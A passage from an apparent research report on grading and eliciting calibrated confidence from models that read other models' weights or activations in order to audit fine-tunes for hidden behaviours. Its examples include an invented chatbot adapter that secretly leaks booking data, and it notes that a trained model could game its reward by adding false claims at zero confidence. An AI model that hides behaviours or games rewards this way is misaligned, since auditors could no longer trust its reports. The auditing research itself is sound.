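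Subtracting avoids the problem because the constant's score doesn't depend on what the reader writes, so the difference between the two scores is still strictly proper. An evaluator can compute that difference for each network, then resample the networks to check whether the reader's advantage over the constant persists across resamples.

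## Grading and scoring a structured description

The scores in the previous section require a grade of 1 or 0 for every claim, but free prose is rarely clear enough to grade this way. Two graders could disagree about whether "The model has become more commercial" is true, partly true or too vague to check. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by asking the reader for a record with fixed fields and deciding how to grade each field before they see any answers. The invented record below describes an adapter for a customer-service chatbot, and later examples build on it.

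| Field | Question | Allowed answers | Reader's answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What did fine-tuning add to the replies? | One of 20 listed behaviours, or "nothing found" | Promotes products | 80% |
| Trigger | What sets this off? | One of 15 listed triggers, "always on", or "nothing found" | A question about travel | 50% if the behaviour is right |
| Rate | In what share of triggered replies does it appear? | An interval between 0% and 100% | 20% to 60% | 80% |
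| Products | Which products does it promote? | Any of 30 listed products, each with a probability | Hotels, insurance, car hire | 90%, 60%, 30% |

Each question needs a definite right answer. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, discuss the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. Asking for her profession is a poor test of this claim because she is also a comedian, a writer and a presenter, so a different answer needn't be wrong. The trigger field has the same problem. If travel questions and messages in Spanish both set off the promotion, the grader must decide beforehand whether naming one is enough.

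The matching rule determines which answers count as the same. When Kundu asked Claude which Atari game a network had learned, the grader compared only the last line of the reply with a fixed list of accepted names. It gave no credit for a second choice and rejected any final answer with two names. It also rejected "Pac-Man" for a network trained on Ms. Pac-Man, which is a different game. Kundu wrote these rules before sending the first prompt, so the answers couldn't influence them.

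A reader also needs a way to report that there is nothing to find. In the tests of what a whole network had learned to do, Kundu's prompts all allowed "untrained" as an answer, in the same words, and Claude chose it for all ten untrained networks. Without that option, Claude would have had to name a task and could have expressed doubt only through low confidence. Including the option tests the reader only if it is the right answer for some of the targets.

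### How loose grading changes the apparent calibration

Kundu's experiment with diffusion models shows how much the grader matters. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture in small steps. Kundu trained three, each with 28,000 weights, to draw filled circles, squares or triangles on a 16-by-16 grid. Claude saw the weights as text and had to describe the picture, sketch it and state its confidence, without running anything. It made five attempts at each model.

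The main rule searched Claude's description for words listed under each shape and chose the shape whose word appeared first. In all five attempts at the circle model, Claude answered that the model drew handwritten digits, but one description mentioned a ring shaped like a zero. The rule counted that answer as correct because "ring" was on the list for circles. A separate program graded the sketches by measuring each one's overlap with templates of the three shapes. It always matched each sketch to one of the three, and it passed all 15, including a "3" and a "2".

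| Grading | Correct | Average stated confidence | Apparent underconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch program | 15 of 15 (100%) | 49% | 51 points |
| Word rule | 9 of 15 (60%) | 49% | 11 points |
| Word rule without the "ring" match | 8 of 15 (53%) | 49% | 4 points |

The confidence numbers are the same in every row, but someone who trusted the sketch program would conclude that Claude should roughly double its confidence, while the strictest grading suggests that the average was about right. The individual numbers were of little use under any grading because they stayed between 35% and 60% whether Claude was right or wrong. Kundu kept both rules after seeing the problem and reported both results, which was the right choice because a grader who changes the rules afterwards can pick the result.

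Giving a reader several chances also raises its score. ceselder's *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)* reports results for one reader that answered three prompts, twice each, about each of the 56 AuditBench models. At least one of the six answers matched the hidden behaviour for 48.2% of the models (27), but only 13.1% of all answers matched (about 44 of 336). Six independent attempts with a 13.1% chance each would produce at least one match 57% of the time, so the higher figure mostly reflects the number of attempts.

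If this reader had given every answer 13% confidence, its average confidence would have matched its accuracy on single answers but been 35 points too low by the any-match count. An auditor who receives one answer needs the probability that this answer is correct. Scores also depend on the reference descriptions. According to ceselder, replacing the official AuditBench descriptions with loose paraphrases multiplies scores by about 1.3 to 2.5.

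Word lists can't cover free text, so many studies use another language model to judge whether a claim matches the truth. Suppose the judge gets one verdict in ten wrong at random. The judge will mark as true only 86% of the claims to which a calibrated reader gives 95% confidence (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). The reader looks nine points overconfident at that level, although its 50% claims still look calibrated.

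Judge errors also make a reader's confidence scores look worse at separating true claims from false ones. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) shows that with equal numbers of true and false claims, random errors at rate e lower an AUROC of A by about e × |2A − 1|. If the judge mislabels one claim in ten, a perfect reader appears to have an AUROC of 0.90 and a reader at 0.70 appears to have 0.66, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.24.

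The choice of judge can matter more than the difference a study is trying to measure. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of training language models to be more factual and found that the judge affected the scores more than any of the methods did. A judge may also make more errors in one direction than the other. Suppose it accepts 60 claims out of 100, and is right on 95% of those but on only 60% of the ones it rejects. Then 73 of the claims are true (57 accepted and 16 rejected). A reader that gave every claim 73% confidence would be calibrated but would look 13 points overconfident, because the judge accepted only 60%. Regrading separate samples of accepted and rejected claims is therefore better than estimating one overall error rate, which would hide the difference. A judge built from a similar language model may also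 make the same mistakes as the reader, and Amit and colleagues warn that errors of this kind can distort AUROC systematically.

### Confidence in one field and in the whole record

The chatbot record gives 80% for the behaviour and 50% for the trigger. The 80% is a marginal probability, the chance that the behaviour field is right regardless of the others. The 50% is conditional, the chance that the trigger is right if the behaviour is. The joint probability that both are right is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. An auditor who plans to reproduce the promotion by asking about travel should rely on this 40%.

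The marginal probability that the trigger is right depends partly on how likely it is to be right when the behaviour is wrong. For example, if travel questions actually set off refusals, the trigger could be right even though the behaviour was wrong. If the reader assigns a 10% chance to the trigger being right when the behaviour is wrong, the marginal probability is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. If the matching rule accepts a trigger only alongside the right behaviour, the marginal probability is 0.40.

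Each kind of probability can have its own Brier score.

| Outcome | Probability | Behaviour at 80% | Trigger at 50%, given the behaviour | Both at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Only the behaviour right | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Behaviour wrong | 0.2 | 0.64 | Not scored | 0.16 |

The conditional claim works like a bet that is called off when its condition fails. Counting it as wrong in the bottom row would push the reader towards writing 40%, the joint probability. Skipping that row keeps 50% as the best report but leaves fewer triggers to score, and they come from the networks the reader understood best.

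With the log score, scoring the behaviour and then the trigger gives the same total as scoring the pair at once, since −ln 0.8 − ln 0.5 = −ln 0.4. Brier scores don't combine this way, so adding up all three columns would count the behaviour more than once.

Good calibration on each field doesn't guarantee good calibration on the whole record. Suppose the behaviour is right for half of the networks, the trigger is right for half, and the reader gives 50% to each. Both could be right together for half of the networks or for none, and the separate scores would be identical. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25%, which is correct only if the errors are independent. Ahmed's revised prompt asks for separate confidences in the type of image and the meaning of each output, which also don't determine how likely the answers are to be right together.

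Errors within one answer probably aren't independent. Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 language models on long tasks that a program can grade exactly, such as multiplying matrices. When 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right. Amit and colleagues also edited partial answers to test whether early errors cause later ones, using a DNA task in which every item depends only on the input. Corrupting earlier items made the next item less likely to be right. A reader that writes the wrong behaviour first may well carry the mistake into the trigger, which is a good reason to ask for its confidence in the trigger conditional on the behaviour.

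Some combinations of probabilities are incoherent, meaning they can't all be right. A joint probability can't be higher than either marginal or lower than their sum minus 1. If the model gives the behaviour 80% and the trigger 60%, the joint probability must lie between 40% and 60%. It must also equal the behaviour's probability times the probability of the trigger given the behaviour. A model that answers each question in a separate prompt can easily break these rules.

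Incoherent probabilities worsen the Brier score whichever claims are true. Suppose the reader gives 80% to "promotes products" and 90% to "promotes products when asked about travel", even though the second claim implies the first. Changing both numbers to 85% lowers the total Brier score from 0.05 to 0.045 if both claims are true, from 0.85 to 0.745 if only the broader one is, and from 1.45 to 1.445 if neither is. An evaluator can therefore detect the incoherence without knowing anything about the target network.

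### Vague claims

If the behaviour field accepted free text, the reader could improve its score by making vaguer claims. "Changes how the model answers some questions" might warrant 95% confidence, while "promotes products when asked about travel" warrants only 40%. If both confidences are calibrated, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the vague claim and 0.24 for the specific one. The vague claim scores about five times better, even though it hardly helps the auditor.

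The remedy is to ask how much each claim adds to its base rate. Suppose the vague claim is true of 90% of the adapters in the test and the specific one of 1%. If a claim has confidence p and base rate b, its expected information in bits is

p log₂(p/b) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − b)).

This is how much a calibrated reader's base-2 log score should beat that of someone who only states the base rate. For the specific claim, the two terms are 2.13 and −0.43, which total about 1.7 bits. For the vague claim, they are 0.074 and −0.050, which total about 0.02 bits.

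| Claim | Confidence | Base rate | Expected Brier score | Expected gain in Brier score | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 95% | 90% | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.02 bits |
| Specific | 40% | 1% | 0.24 | 0.152 | 1.7 bits |

The gain in Brier score, which is (p − b)² by the identity from the previous section, ranks the claims the same way. The specific claim is still more likely to be false than true. If it is false, the reader loses 0.7 bits compared with the base rate, and if it is true, the reader gains 5.3 bits.

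The evaluator can estimate the base rate of a free-text claim by grading it against the other networks in the test with the same rule. A loose rule will accept the claim for many networks, which raises the base rate and removes some of the undeserved credit. Rare claims need a large pool of networks, because in a pool of 100 adapters a base rate of 1% is a single match. A claim with no matches would appear to carry unlimited information unless the evaluator sets a minimum base rate.

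A claim can also be informative without being important. A reader might correctly report that the training data mentions a particular hotel in Leeds, which carries many bits of information but is of no use to an auditor. Amatya and colleagues found a similar problem in ordinary long answers, where filtering out claims irrelevant to the question lowered the measured share of correct claims by 4 to 15 percentage points. One of the training methods they tested, FactGRPO, rewards any claim that evidence supports, and 36% of the biographies produced with it contained irrelevant claims.

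### Behaviour that the reader leaves out

Suppose the chatbot also sends customers' booking details to an outside address. If the reader chooses which claims to make and never mentions this, the omission doesn't worsen its calibration or lower its information score.

A fixed schema makes the reader answer some questions it could otherwise skip. If every record includes the question "Does the model send user data elsewhere?", the reader must give a probability, and an answer of 3% for this chatbot would count heavily against the reader. Fixed questions also let us compare readers on the same claims. However, they cover only what the schema's author thought of, and the worst hidden behaviour may be one that nobody anticipated. Including a question about how likely it is that the network has another deliberate change, not mentioned in the record, partly allows for this. Researchers who built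 the target can grade that answer.

The scorer can also choose questions for each network after the reader has written its description. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) uses this approach to train a model that decides what to keep in an assistant's long-term memory. A second model answers questions using only the stored notes. Some questions are about material that the first model shouldn't have stored, and the right answer to them is that no such record exists. Without these questions, the best strategy would be to store everything. A test of weight readers could likewise mix questions about behaviours that the researchers built in with questions about plausible behaviours that they didn't. A description that hints at everything would then do badly on the questions about absent behaviours.

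Another option is to let the reader write freely and measure omissions separately. Precision is the share of the reader's claims that are true, and recall is the share of the facts that it found. Many studies of long answers don't have a complete list of facts, so they use a substitute for recall. Amatya and colleagues describe the usual one. If S of T claims are supported, precision is S/T and recall is S/K, capped at 1, where K is the number of facts a good answer should contain. F1@K is their harmonic mean. When K is 20, a description with 20 supported claims out of 25 has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1@K of 0.89, even if all the supported claims are about a single topic, such as hotels.

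Researchers who fine-tune the targets themselves know what they put in, so they can list the built-in changes and count how many the reader found. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also weights each reference fact by its relevance and prominence. Suppose the chatbot has three minor changes with a weight of 1 each, and a data leak with a weight of 7. A reader that finds only the minor changes has a plain recall of 75% and a weighted recall of 30%. The weights are a judgement about what matters, so the researchers should set them before the test, like the matching rules.

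Penalties for false claims can increase omissions. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) trains a language model to write separate claims with a confidence for each. In the last stage of training, a true claim earns 0.4 points and a false one loses 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected score only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. The same reward would teach a weight reader to leave out the travel trigger, which it gives a 40% probability, even though that claim carries 1.7 bits. For auditing, it seems better to keep such claims in the record with their low probabilities and let the auditor decide which to check.

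### Numbers and lists

The rate field holds a number that the reader can't be expected to match exactly, so the reader gives an interval that should contain the true rate 80% of the time. Counting how often it does isn't enough, because a reader could reach 80% by answering "0% to 100%" for four networks out of five and giving a very narrow interval that misses for the fifth.

Gneiting and Raftery describe an interval score that also penalizes width. For an 80% interval, the score is the interval's width plus, if the true value falls outside it, ten times the distance from that value to the nearest endpoint. Lower scores are better. All values in the table are in percentage points.

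| Interval | Score if the true rate is 35% | Score if the true rate is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 60% | 40 | 40 + 10 × 10 = 140 |
| 30% to 40% | 10 | 10 + 10 × 30 = 310 |
| 0% to 100% | 100 | 100 |

With a factor of ten, an honest interval gets the best expected score. Raising the upper end by one point always adds one point to the penalty, and it removes ten whenever the true value lies further up. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as there is more than a 10% chance that the true value is above the upper end. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best interval leaves 10% on each side. For a 90% interval, the factor is 20.

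If the reader gives a full probability distribution for the rate, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) can score the whole distribution. For every possible threshold, the evaluator calculates the Brier score of the reader's probability that the rate is at or below that threshold. The CRPS is the integral of these scores over all thresholds.

Suppose the reader gives 25% to a rate of 20%, 50% to a rate of 40% and 25% to a rate of 60%, and the true rate is 40%. For thresholds from 20 to 40, the reader's probability that the rate is at or below the threshold is 0.25, and the correct value is 0. For thresholds from 40 to 60, the reader's probability is 0.75 and the correct value is 1. The difference is 0.25 in both ranges, so each contributes 20 × 0.25² = 1.25, and the CRPS is 2.5 points. If the true rate were 70%, the CRPS would be 22.5. A reader that wrote only "40%" would score 0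 in the first case and 30 in the second, because the CRPS of a single number is its distance from the truth.

The true rate also has to be estimated. If researchers ask the chatbot 100 travel questions and it promotes something in 35 replies, the standard error is nearly five percentage points. They need to fix the set of questions in advance, since different travel questions could produce a different rate.

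The reader gives each item in the product list its own probability, and the evaluator scores each one as a yes-or-no claim. Suppose the chatbot really promotes hotels and luggage. The three products the reader listed have squared errors of 0.01, 0.36 and 0.09. The reader didn't list luggage, and scoring only the listed items would ignore that omission.

To score an omission, the schema can give every unlisted product a default probability, say 2%. The omitted luggage then adds a squared error of 0.98², or 0.96, which is two-thirds of the total for all 30 products. The average per product is only 0.048, because 26 of the products were easy to rule out. By comparison, a constant forecast of 2 in 30 for every product would score 0.062.

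Grading also needs rules for duplicates and order. If a reader lists "hotels" and "hotel rooms", the evaluator should merge them before grading, or one correct guess will count twice. When order matters, a single missing item can shift everything after it. Amit and colleagues give the example of a model that writes 1, 3 when the right sequence is 1, 1, 1, 1, 3. Comparing position by position gives a recall of 20%, and matching the final 3 as well raises it to 40%. They use strict positions in their main results, which makes sense for matrices but would be too harsh for a list of products.

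### Studies of claim-level calibration

The main 2026 studies of claim-level calibration use language models that answer questions or extract information from documents. None involves reading weights, so they are only indirect evidence of what to expect from weight readers.

Bouchard and colleagues compared many ways of assigning a confidence to each claim. Five language models wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 questions on science and geography. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also split all the answers, including its own, into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The simplest good method sampled ten more answers to the same question and measured how strongly they supported the claim on average. Its AUROC was the best or within 0.01 of the best in all ten combinations of model and dataset. Methods that built a graph of every claim in every answer took more work and did almost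 no better.

The best AUROC in each combination was between 0.67 and 0.80, but ECE was rarely below 0.1, so these methods were better at ranking claims than at giving calibrated probabilities. Dropping the less confident half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised accuracy from 72% to about 90% but made the answers much shorter.

Liu and Wang trained Llama-3.1-8B's confidence directly. An automatic checker marked each claim, and a larger model then rewrote the confidences to fit the marks, leaving the claims unchanged. They trained the model to prefer the corrected version. A later stage rewarded true claims but ignored the text containing the confidences, to avoid disturbing them. On FactBench, a general test of factual answers, AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667. On biographies, the trained model was more accurate than the original but did worse on every measure of confidence.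 The last column below adds the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to each model's accuracy.

| Test and model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench, trained | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.667 | 0.195 | 0.132 |
| Biographies, trained | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 | 0.268 | 0.225 |
| Biographies, original | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.691 | 0.239 | 0.248 |

Liu and Wang attribute the original model's better results on biographies to its low accuracy and uniformly low confidence. That could explain the ECE, but not the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidences. The trained model also scored worse than the constant forecast on both tests, so its confidences could help rank claims but needed further adjustment before they could be used as probabilities.

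Liu and Wang also tried rewarding accuracy and calibration together, by adding one minus the Brier score to the reward for each claim. About 95% of the confidences ended up above 90%. They attribute this to the growing share of true claims during training, which made high confidence a safe choice. The model could also increase its reward by adding false claims with 0% confidence, since each would earn 0 + 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 points under the same penalty of 0.6 per claim.

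*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) tests a method that works without training the language model. It splits an answer into claims of at most 15 words and gives each a confidence based on token probabilities or the model's own assessment, sometimes combined with agreement across repeated answers. It then adjusts these confidences using labelled examples. A simpler alternative, temperature scaling, adjusts one confidence for the whole answer with a single fitted parameter. The table compares the ECE of the two methods on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and on questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

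| Model | TriviaQA, by claim | TriviaQA, temperature scaling | TruthfulQA, by claim | TruthfulQA, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.200 | 0.045 | 0.506 | 0.154 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.123 | 0.042 | 0.376 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.126 | 0.044 | 0.419 | 0.066 |
| GPT-4o | 0.006 | 0.096 | 0.412 | 0.118 |

The claim-level method won one of eight comparisons, and even there its Brier score (0.208 against 0.165) and AUROC (0.623 against 0.765) were worse. The comparison is rough, though, because one method scores claims and the other scores whole answers. Abbasli and colleagues say the method failed on TruthfulQA because GPT-4o states common misconceptions fluently and confidently, and the method passes that confidence on. A weight reader that falls back on what fine-tunes usually contain could fail the same way.

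Amit and colleagues avoided judge error by using tasks with exact answers. They calculated AUROC by comparing only items from the same answer, and many models scored between 0.45 and 0.7, so their confidence was a weak guide to which items were correct. Pooling items from different answers can give a higher figure, because a model may be more confident on easy tasks. An evaluator of weight readers should therefore calculate AUROC within each record as well as across all of them. A weight reader could score well overall by recognising easy networks, without helping an auditor find which line of a record is wrong.

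Invoice extraction is the closest parallel to filling in a record with fixed fields. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) tests confidence on business documents with 55 possible fields, where leading language models get 26% of the fields wrong. The AUROC was 0.692 for stated confidence and 0.705 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The paper attributes many of the errors to problems the model can't detect, such as unreadable scans, and proposes adding outside evidence, including image quality and whether two different extraction methods agree. A LoRAcle has a similar problem when its direction tokens leave out the strength of the fine-tuning.

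## Ways to elicit confidence from a reader

A reader can write a probability beside each claim, or a researcher can calculate one from the reader's output probabilities or from repeated answers. Torrielli and colleagues compared five methods on activation oracles, which are language models that describe another model's activations. The numbers the oracles wrote were almost useless, but the other four methods helped show which answers were right. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on weight readers, although a few studies have tested parts of it.

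### The five methods

Suppose a reader has to fill in the behaviour field of the chatbot record, which allows 20 listed behaviours.

| Method | Procedure | Requirements | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | Ask the reader how confident it is | Text output only | One short reply |
| Scored labels | Ask the same question and measure the probability of each allowed label | Token probabilities | One short scoring pass per label |
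| Answer probability | Multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Agreement | Ask 20 times and take the most common answer's share | A rule for which answers match | 19 more answers |
| Candidate scoring | Measure the probability of every possible answer and rescale | Token probabilities and a complete list | One scoring pass per candidate |

The reader can state its confidence as a written number. After it answers, it receives a second message, "On a scale of 0 to 100, how confident are you?", and software divides its reply by 100.

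Label scoring replaces the number with five options, from "very low" to "very high". Software measures how probable each label is as the reader's reply, without having the reader write one, and rescales the five probabilities to add up to 100%. Suppose "very high" gets 60%, "high" 30% and "medium" 10%. One confidence score is the weighted average when the labels are given values of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, which is 80% here. Another is the probability of "very high" alone, which is 60%.

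The answer-probability method multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. If the reader gave 0.6 to "promotes" and then 0.9 to "products", the confidence is 54%. This tends to be too low for free text, because some of the probability goes to other wordings with the same meaning, such as "advertises goods".

Agreement avoids that problem by grouping answers with the same meaning. If 13 of 20 answers say in some form that the chatbot promotes products, the confidence is 65%.

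Candidate scoring multiplies the token probabilities for each of the 20 behaviours and divides each product by the sum of all 20. The rescaled values add up to 100%, so if the true behaviour isn't on the list, a wrong one can look almost certain. The list therefore needs a "none of these" option. Keeping the candidates similar in length also helps, because multiplying more probabilities usually gives a smaller product.

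### How the methods did on activation oracles

The secret-word test uses 20 copies of a target model, each fine-tuned to give hints about a different word but never to write it. Software gives the target a prompt such as "Hint me", saves one layer's internal vectors for the last ten tokens of the prompt, and adds them to the oracle's own vectors. The oracle then answers a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?" It never receives any text from the target. Without the added vectors, its input would be identical for all 20 words, so no method could be right more than one time in 20.

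Torrielli and colleagues tested oracles built on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, with 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. They trained the Qwen3.6 oracle themselves, along with 40 new target models for the two largest oracles. Each cell below gives AUROC (higher is better), then ECE (lower is better).

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
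| Written number | 0.52 / 0.58 | 0.40 / 0.75 | 0.50 / 0.78 | 0.53 / 0.56 |
| Scored labels ("very high") | 0.81 / 0.43 | 0.78 / 0.07 | 0.64 / 0.18 | 0.81 / 0.09 |
| Answer probability | 0.84 / 0.26 | 0.84 / 0.13 | 0.67 / 0.04 | 0.91 / 0.15 |
| Agreement, temperature 1 | 0.83 / 0.06 | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.72 / 0.18 | 0.89 / 0.13 |
| Candidate scoring | 0.94 / 0.08 | 0.94 / 0.08 | 0.92 / 0.09 | 0.96 / 0.13 |

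The confidence scores the oracles wrote were nearly always close to 100, although their free-text answers were right only 22% to 43% of the time. On Qwen3.6-27B, the written scores were higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. In one example, where the target was hiding the word "blue", that oracle gave one correct and one incorrect answer and wrote 100% for both. Scoring confidence by agreement among 20 answers gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

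Scoring the labels worked much better, even though the question and the oracle were the same. The probability of "very high" had the lowest ECE in the table on both 27B oracles, but its ECE on Qwen3-8B was 0.43, so an auditor couldn't trust it on a new oracle without checking. On all four oracles, the weighted average of the labels separated right from wrong answers slightly better but had a higher ECE.

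Candidate scoring had the highest AUROC everywhere. It also raised answer accuracy to between 53% and 65%. If an auditor kept only the more confident half of its answers, at least 90% of those would be correct on every oracle.

The methods differ more clearly when each one's Brier score, where lower is better, is compared with that of a constant forecast equal to the method's accuracy. Candidate scoring had less than half the constant's score on all four oracles. Agreement beat the constant on three oracles but did worse on Gemma-2-9B (0.183 against 0.171). Scored labels beat it only on the two 27B oracles, and written numbers did much worse than it on all four.

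Torrielli and colleagues also tried three measures based on injecting the vectors. One repeated the question at five injection strengths, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal level, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. Its AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.76 on three oracles and at chance on Gemma-2-9B. With five answers, the confidence could take only five values, and its ECE was at least 0.40. The check may still be useful as a rough test of whether an answer is stable.

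### The effect of temperature on agreement

Sampling temperature controls how much repeated answers vary. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, the more likely one gets 79% at temperature 0.3 and 55% at temperature 2. An auditor who measured agreement at 0.3 would therefore report much more confidence than one who measured it at 2, even with the same reader and the same weights.

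The table shows the ECE of agreement at several temperatures. Torrielli and colleagues tested temperatures above 1.5 only for the two oracles whose ECE was still falling at that point.

| Temperature | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.334 | 0.479 | 0.613 | 0.453 |
| 0.7 | 0.097 | 0.218 | 0.338 | 0.260 |
| 1.0 | 0.057 | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.134 |
| 1.5 | 0.083 | 0.103 | 0.054 | 0.131 |
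| 2.0 | – | 0.077 | 0.050 | – |

The best temperature ranged from 1.0 on Qwen3-8B to 2.0 on Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers chose the temperature at which average agreement matched accuracy on a few secret words with known answers. Five words were enough to get close to the best ECE. Without known answers, they recommend 1.0, though 1.3 did better on the worst oracle in this study (an ECE of 0.125 against 0.177). High temperatures also lowered accuracy somewhat, for example from 23% at temperature 0.3 to 17% at temperature 2 on Qwen3.6-27B.

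Ten samples gave most of the benefit of 20. ECE was between 0.22 and 0.31 with three samples and between 0.07 and 0.13 with ten.

The AuditBench test of LoRAcles already collects six answers per model, so agreement among them could be measured without collecting more. But the card *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b* gives a sampling temperature of 0.5. At that temperature, agreement for the activation oracles had an ECE between 0.19 and 0.48, so the LoRAcle figure would probably be too high as well.

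### Why written numbers fail and candidate lists help

Torrielli and colleagues attribute the advantage of candidate scoring to surface form competition, in which generic words take probability from the right answer because all possible strings share a fixed total. For example, an oracle might give 30% to "secret", 15% to "password", 12% to the right answer, "blue", and 4% to the other 19 candidate words together. Its most likely free-text answer is "secret", which is wrong. If only the 20 candidates count, "blue" gets 12/16, or 75%.

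The errors fit this explanation well. Of the wrong free-text answers, 98% to 100% named none of the 20 words, and the oracle often wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing at all. On those same samples, candidate scoring found the right word 32% to 48% of the time. Even when none of 20 sampled answers contained the secret word, candidate scoring found it about one time in four. A weight reader could lose probability to stock phrases such as "a helpful assistant" in the same way.

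They blame the written numbers on chat training, which teaches models to express high confidence whether or not they are right. The most likely label was "very high" on almost every sample, so an oracle that wrote a label would have been no more informative than one that wrote a number. The useful information was in the probabilities of the other labels.

This seems plausible, but the study didn't include an oracle built on a model without chat training, which would have been a more direct test. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) offers some further evidence from ordinary language models. A linear model explained about 75% of the variation in their written confidence from the internal state just after the answer, but only about 20% from the state that produces the answer's first token. Altering that earlier state didn't change the written confidence. The written number therefore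 seems to come from a separate assessment of the finished answer, which would explain how it can fail to reflect uncertainty that is visible in the answer's probabilities.

### Evidence from models that read weights

The oracles in this study read activations, so their results may not carry over to models that read weights. The best reason to expect some transfer is that LoRAcles receive their input in almost the same way. The oracles add their vectors at layer 1 using the formula in the *LoRAcle* card, and both are chat models with an adapter. The oracles' written numbers also failed much as those of ordinary language models do, so the problem doesn't appear to depend on one kind of input.

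However, an oracle gets ten vectors from one layer and answers with a single word, whereas the LoRAcle gets thousands of direction tokens covering every layer and writes a description. Directions in weight matrices may also be harder to interpret than activations. The *LoRAcles* training data has columns for questions and answers but none for confidence, so any confidence number a LoRAcle writes would probably reflect its original chat training more than anything it learned about weights.

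*Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) provides a partial test of scoring known answers. Its reader is a copy of Qwen3-14B trained to describe a weight update temporarily added to its own weights. When the reader made 100 attempts per update in free text, at least one description was right for only 16% of behaviours and 2% of facts. For most updates, agreement among the samples can't identify the right description, because none of the samples contains it.

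But the reader's token probabilities contained more information than the descriptions it wrote. Each token of the correct description was on average about 13% more likely with the matching update than with another update of the same type. Over a 30-token description, that would compound to a factor of about 40. This resembles the gain from candidate scoring on the oracles. However, Chen and colleagues don't report how often the correct description would score higher than every alternative in a list, which an auditor would need to know before using these scores as probabilities.

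*Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest direct test. It used 60 small networks, each trained to store a picture of one of six shapes as a function of position. A language model received the weights as text, with a menu that randomly assigned the shapes to the letters A to F. For Qwen3.5-27B, the researchers scored the six letters directly, and the likeliest letter was right for 7 of the 60 networks. It was right for 9 when the weights were removed from the prompt, and for all 60 when the shape's name replaced them. The model could use the menu but got nothing useful from the weights, and scoring candidate answers can't recover information that a reader never extracts.

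GPT-6 Astra read the same weights well, with 52 and 54 correct answers in two rounds. In a later round with three answers per network, it was right 88.3% of the time, and two answers to an identical prompt matched 86.7% of the time. The figures for GPT-6.1 Sol were 86.7% and 83.3%. For both models, agreement would therefore have been about equal to accuracy on average. GPT-6 Luna was right only 30% to 35% of the time in the first two rounds, but its answers matched for at least 61% of the networks, so agreement would have badly overstated its accuracy. Cha and colleagues didn't measure calibration, and these averages don't show whether the matching answers were the correct ones.

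### Wording the request for a written number

Some commercial models return only text, so only written numbers and agreement are available. Agreement can be expensive when the weights fill tens of thousands of tokens. Claude's written numbers have also been more informative than the oracles' in weight-reading tests, so the request is worth wording carefully.

Models usually start out overconfident. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten answers per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses had confidence below 50%, and the models favoured the same few high numbers when they were wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found an average confidence of 88% but an accuracy of 79% across 11 older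 commercial and open models. The gap was largest on hard questions. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. Reading weights is hard for current models, so a similar gap seems likely there.

A reader can give its confidence **before or after its answer**. *CALIBER* (2026) defines confidence given before the answer as the chance that the model will solve the problem, and confidence given after it as the chance that this particular answer is right. An auditor needs the second. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two on 1,800 samples in each subject area and found that confidence given after the answer was usually better calibrated and more predictive. The improvement was generally modest and was largest in mathematics.

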